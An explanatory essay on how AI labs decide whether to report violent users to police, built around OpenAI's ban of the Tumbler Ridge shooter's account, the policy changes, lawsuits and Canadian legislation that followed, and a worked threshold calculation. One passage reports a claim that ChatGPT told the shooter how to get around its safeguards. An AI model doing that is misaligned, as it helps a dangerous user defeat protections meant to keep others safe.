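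Labs could reasonably share indicators such as a reseller's system prompt or a batch of virtual card numbers routinely, because these can help another lab without revealing what any customer discussed. A warning that a named person has talked about violence reveals much more, and a mistaken one could cut that person off from every major model. Sharing such a warning needs much stronger evidence, and police may be a better recipient than a competitor.

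### What OpenAI saw before Tumbler Ridge

On 10 February 2026 an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. Q107's *Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT activity flagged internally 7 months before tragedy* reports that the victims were the shooter's mother and half-brother at home, then five students and an educator at the local secondary school. About 25 more people were injured, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026).

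OpenAI had banned the shooter's ChatGPT account in June 2025. The best primary source on that decision is a letter from O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, to Canada's artificial intelligence minister, Evan Solomon. An automated system detected the account and sent it to human reviewers, who considered whether it broke OpenAI's rules and whether to tell police. They found a violation and closed the account, but they did not find "credible and imminent planning", OpenAI's threshold for telling police.

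Fortune (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that the chats described gun violence and that about a dozen OpenAI employees debated whether to alert the authorities. Some wanted to, but the company's leaders decided against it, according to Edelson's *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*. Edelson is a law firm critical of OpenAI, but CP24 (2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed staff had considered a referral.

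OpenAI contacted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) only after the shooting. Once the shooter's name was public, staff found a second ChatGPT account that OpenAI's system for catching returning banned users had missed, and they reported it to police too.

The monitoring worked in June insofar as software found the account and people read the chats. But banning the account did little to reduce the danger. The ban alerted the shooter that OpenAI had noticed something, but it did not alert anyone who could have visited the home or looked for weapons. It may also have made the shooter harder to monitor, since any later warning signs would have appeared in an account that OpenAI had not connected to the first.

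Nobody can know whether a call to the RCMP would have prevented the attack. Police might have spoken to the shooter and found no grounds to do more. The public has only part of the record. According to *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI* (Vennavally-Rao, 2026), an American journalist published some of the conversations in September 2026 and reported that ChatGPT had told the shooter how to get around its safeguards. If so, the model contributed to the problem that OpenAI's reviewers were trying to judge.

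### What OpenAI changed

Solomon summoned OpenAI's representatives to Ottawa on 24 February. Lethbridge News Now's *Federal officials express ‘disappointment’ after OpenAI meeting over B.C. shooting* (2026) quotes him as saying they brought no "substantial new safety measures". BetaKit's *OpenAI says it would have reported Tumbler Ridge shooter to police* reports that the justice minister threatened legislation.

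In her letter two days later, O'Leary promised a direct contact for Canadian police, better detection of banned users who return, and periodic reviews of the thresholds in the automated systems. She also described a looser test for referrals, under which reviewers no longer need to see the target, means and timing of an attack in the conversation. Mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. She wrote that OpenAI would report the June account under the new test if it discovered the account today.

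OpenAI had begun to refine its criteria with experts "several months" before the letter. If the new test was in use before 10 February, the account qualified for a referral while there was still time to make one. O'Leary did not mention a review of older bans. A lab that lowers its threshold for referrals could recheck recently banned accounts against the new one, at least where it still has the conversations.

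OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety*, published on 28 April 2026, describes how the company decides whether to notify police. Software flags an account, and a trained reviewer reads the conversation in context. The reviewer can dismiss the case, ban the user or send it for a deeper investigation, which uses structured criteria to assess the risk. OpenAI notifies police if it finds an "imminent and credible risk" to others.

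The word "imminent" is hard to reconcile with the Tumbler Ridge case, where the shooting came more than seven months after the ban. If "imminent" means within days, even a reviewer who knew the date of the attack would not have reported it in June. OpenAI may now use the word more loosely, or its experts may read the same chats as a sign of more immediate danger, but its public description doesn't make clear which.

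A few days before that post, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised to the town. Futurism's *Too Little, Too Late* quotes him as saying he was "deeply sorry that we did not alert law enforcement" and notes that the April post never mentioned Tumbler Ridge. When families filed further lawsuits, British Columbia's attorney general, Niki Sharma (2026), said OpenAI had not yet matched its commitments with meaningful action for the people most affected.

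OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, notes that the company gave no earlier figure and no breakdown by country, type of threat or outcome. Governments sent OpenAI 28 emergency requests for data in the first half of the year. OpenAI now seems to approach police about danger far more often than police approach OpenAI, although the figures cover different periods and may count different things.

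One of the news stories that OpenAI cited as evidence of success shows how serious the consequences of a referral can be. OpenAI told the FBI about a Brazilian farmer who had allegedly discussed killing his eight-year-old son and attacking police. The FBI informed Brazil's justice ministry, and the man spent 54 days in detention. He was released with an electronic bracelet and an order to stay away from his son. His lawyer denies that he is guilty and argues that OpenAI handed over only what the man typed, without ChatGPT's replies. Those replies could matter a great deal, because they could show whether he wrote a violent sentence unprompted or after the model suggested a crime story.

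OpenAI has promised a Community Safety Report every six months, starting in early 2027. It has not committed to publishing how many referrals turned out to be mistaken, the figure outsiders would most need to judge its threshold for making them.

### Lawsuits and a Canadian bill

British Columbia and the local school board sued OpenAI and Altman in California on 21 September 2026. The security writer P. K. Sharma counts it as the 38th Tumbler Ridge case against the company in that court (*B.C. sues OpenAI*, 2026). The province alleges that reviewers recommended telling the RCMP and that OpenAI's leaders refused. It wants the company to pay for policing, health care and a replacement school, among other things. No court has ruled on these allegations.

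The central claim rests on *Tarasoff*, a 1976 case in which the California Supreme Court held that a psychotherapist who knows a patient is dangerous must take reasonable steps to protect the intended victim. No court has applied that duty to an AI company. A therapist has examined the patient and has a professional relationship with them, whereas OpenAI's staff will never meet its hundreds of millions of users. The province can reply that OpenAI's staff did examine this user and discussed whether to call police. A second claim is that OpenAI negligently let someone return to ChatGPT after banning them for violent misuse. OpenAI has not yet responded to the substance of the claims and maintains that they should be heard in British Columbia.

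Canada's government introduced Bill C-34, an online safety bill, in June. The Canadian Press' *Feds’ AI bill good ‘first step’* (2026) reports that the bill would require chatbot companies to act "responsibly" and to have crisis protocols for conversations about self-harm, suicide or violence.

The bill's provisions on police notification would require social media companies to disclose to a new commission their criteria, "if any", for telling police about a risk of death or serious injury, according to the text on the Parliament of Canada website. The companies would also have to report how often they told police and which agencies they told. Epoch Times' *Bill C-34’s AI provisions put privacy and access to information at risk* describes a similar clause for chatbot companies. A company with no criteria could apparently comply with that clause by saying so. British Columbia's government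 welcomed the bill but had wanted a stronger one, according to The Canadian Press' *B.C. welcomes online safety bill, despite shortfalls, AG Niki Sharma says* (2026). In early November, a parliamentary committee was preparing to begin hearings later that month, according to Geist's *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?* (2026).

Article 18 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires hosting services to inform the authorities when they learn of information that suggests a crime threatening someone's life or safety. It is less clear whether a private conversation with a chatbot counts as hosting. US federal law has no general duty to report threats of violence like the one for child abuse, but it lets communications companies disclose messages in an emergency.

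### Where to set the threshold

An abuse image is usually evidence of a crime by itself, but a violent conversation is usually only very weak evidence that someone will commit one, because novelists, frightened people and angry teenagers write about violence too. Since real attackers are so rare, even a good monitor will flag mostly innocent people.

A simple calculation shows why a low threshold can still seem right. Let p be the chance that a user will attack someone, and q the chance that police would prevent the attack if they knew about it. A referral does more good than harm when:

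p × q × harm of an attack > (1 − p) × harm of a mistaken referral

Suppose that an attack is 1,000 times as bad as a mistaken police visit and that police could prevent half of the attacks reported to them. On these numbers, a lab should report a user whenever p, the probability that the user will attack, is above 1/501, or about 0.2%, which includes users who are 99.8% likely to be harmless.

The weak point is q, which falls if police receive more reports than they can handle. Suppose that they have time to investigate 50 reports a week and choose among them at random:

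| | Strict threshold | Loose threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Reports per week | 50 | 1,000 |
| Real threats among them | 4 | 8 |
| Real threats that police investigate, on average | 4 | 0.4 |

With the looser threshold, the lab reports twice as many real threats, but police reach only a tenth as many as they would with the stricter one. The lab could avoid much of this loss by ranking its reports, so that police started with the 50 most serious. Low-ranked reports might still be useful if police could compare them with other records, such as a recent gun purchase or an earlier complaint from a relative. Ranking works only if it is accurate and police trust it enough to leave most reports uninvestigated, which few officers would want to have to justify after Tumbler Ridge.

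The harm of a mistaken referral also varies. According to Edelson, OpenAI told the Globe and Mail that frequent referrals could cause "distress" to a young person if officers arrived unannounced. In the United States, an armed visit to someone in a mental health crisis can end in that person's death. Elsewhere, a government might treat criticism of an official as a threat. A lab that serves many countries may need a higher threshold for referral where it has reason to distrust the police. Users can appeal a ban from OpenAI, but they have little chance to correct a mistaken referral because a police visit can't be undone.

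OpenAI has added steps it can take before a referral. Constantin (2026) reports in *ChatGPT teen safety* that ChatGPT will be able to end a conversation with someone who seems fixated on seriously harming another person, and that OpenAI may pause the account if this keeps happening. Since July, parents with linked accounts have received an alert when OpenAI closes a teenager's account over violence. These steps can interrupt someone without involving police, and a parent can do more than an account pause. In Tumbler Ridge, though, the shooter's mother was one of the victims, and an alert could sometimes put a parent in danger.

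The June case seems to call for a rule about bans. If a lab bans a user because of violence and its staff disagree about calling police, an outside expert could review the case within a day or two. This would cover far fewer people than lowering the threshold for calling police for all users. The review might not have changed the decision in June, but the company's leaders would not have made it alone.

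### The privacy objection

People tell chatbots about fantasies, grudges and fears that they would not post in public or admit to a friend. Many critics argue that if users know an employee may read those conversations and call the police, some will keep quiet, including people with violent thoughts who want help to control them. The lab would then lose both the warning and the chance to direct them to a doctor.

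The Epoch Times article also predicts that chatbot companies will treat the Canadian disclosure rule as encouragement to share sensitive chats, giving police private communications they would otherwise need a judge's permission to obtain. The government's own analysis, Department of Justice Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026), lists freedom of expression and protection from unreasonable search among the rights the bill engages.

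Labs already scan most conversations for other misuse, so an automated check for violence adds little intrusion, but human review adds much more. A classifier that scores a conversation and discards the result intrudes far less than an employee who reads it, and the employee intrudes less than a police officer. OpenAI limits what its reviewers can see and sends only a small share of cases for deeper investigation, though users have to take the company's word for this.

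Defenders of monitoring also point to therapists, who promise confidentiality but make an exception for serious danger. The comparison supports the privacy side too, because a therapist can ask the patient what they meant, watch how they react and see them again next week, while a reviewer at a lab has only a transcript and perhaps a false name.

A better reply is that a chatbot writes half of the conversation, whereas a phone company only carries a threat from one person to another. Bill C-34 exempts private messaging features from its duties, according to Osler's *Bill C-34 at a glance*. But if ChatGPT encouraged a user's violent plans or explained how to avoid its safeguards, OpenAI could hardly argue that it was only respecting the user's privacy. This gives a lab a strong reason to check its model's replies and stop the model from helping, but a weaker reason to send the user's words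 to the police when the model gave no help or encouragement.

The law could also discourage labs from reviewing users' chats. British Columbia's case depends heavily on OpenAI's reviewers having read the chats. A company that had never reviewed them, or had kept no conversations, would have known less and might have been harder to sue. The same thing has happened with child abuse material, which American companies must report only if they know about it. In 2023 Apple, which searched for little of it, sent NCMEC 267 reports, while Google sent more than a million. Requiring companies to search would remove this incentive, but American courts might then treat them as agents of the government, which generally needs a warrant to read private messages.
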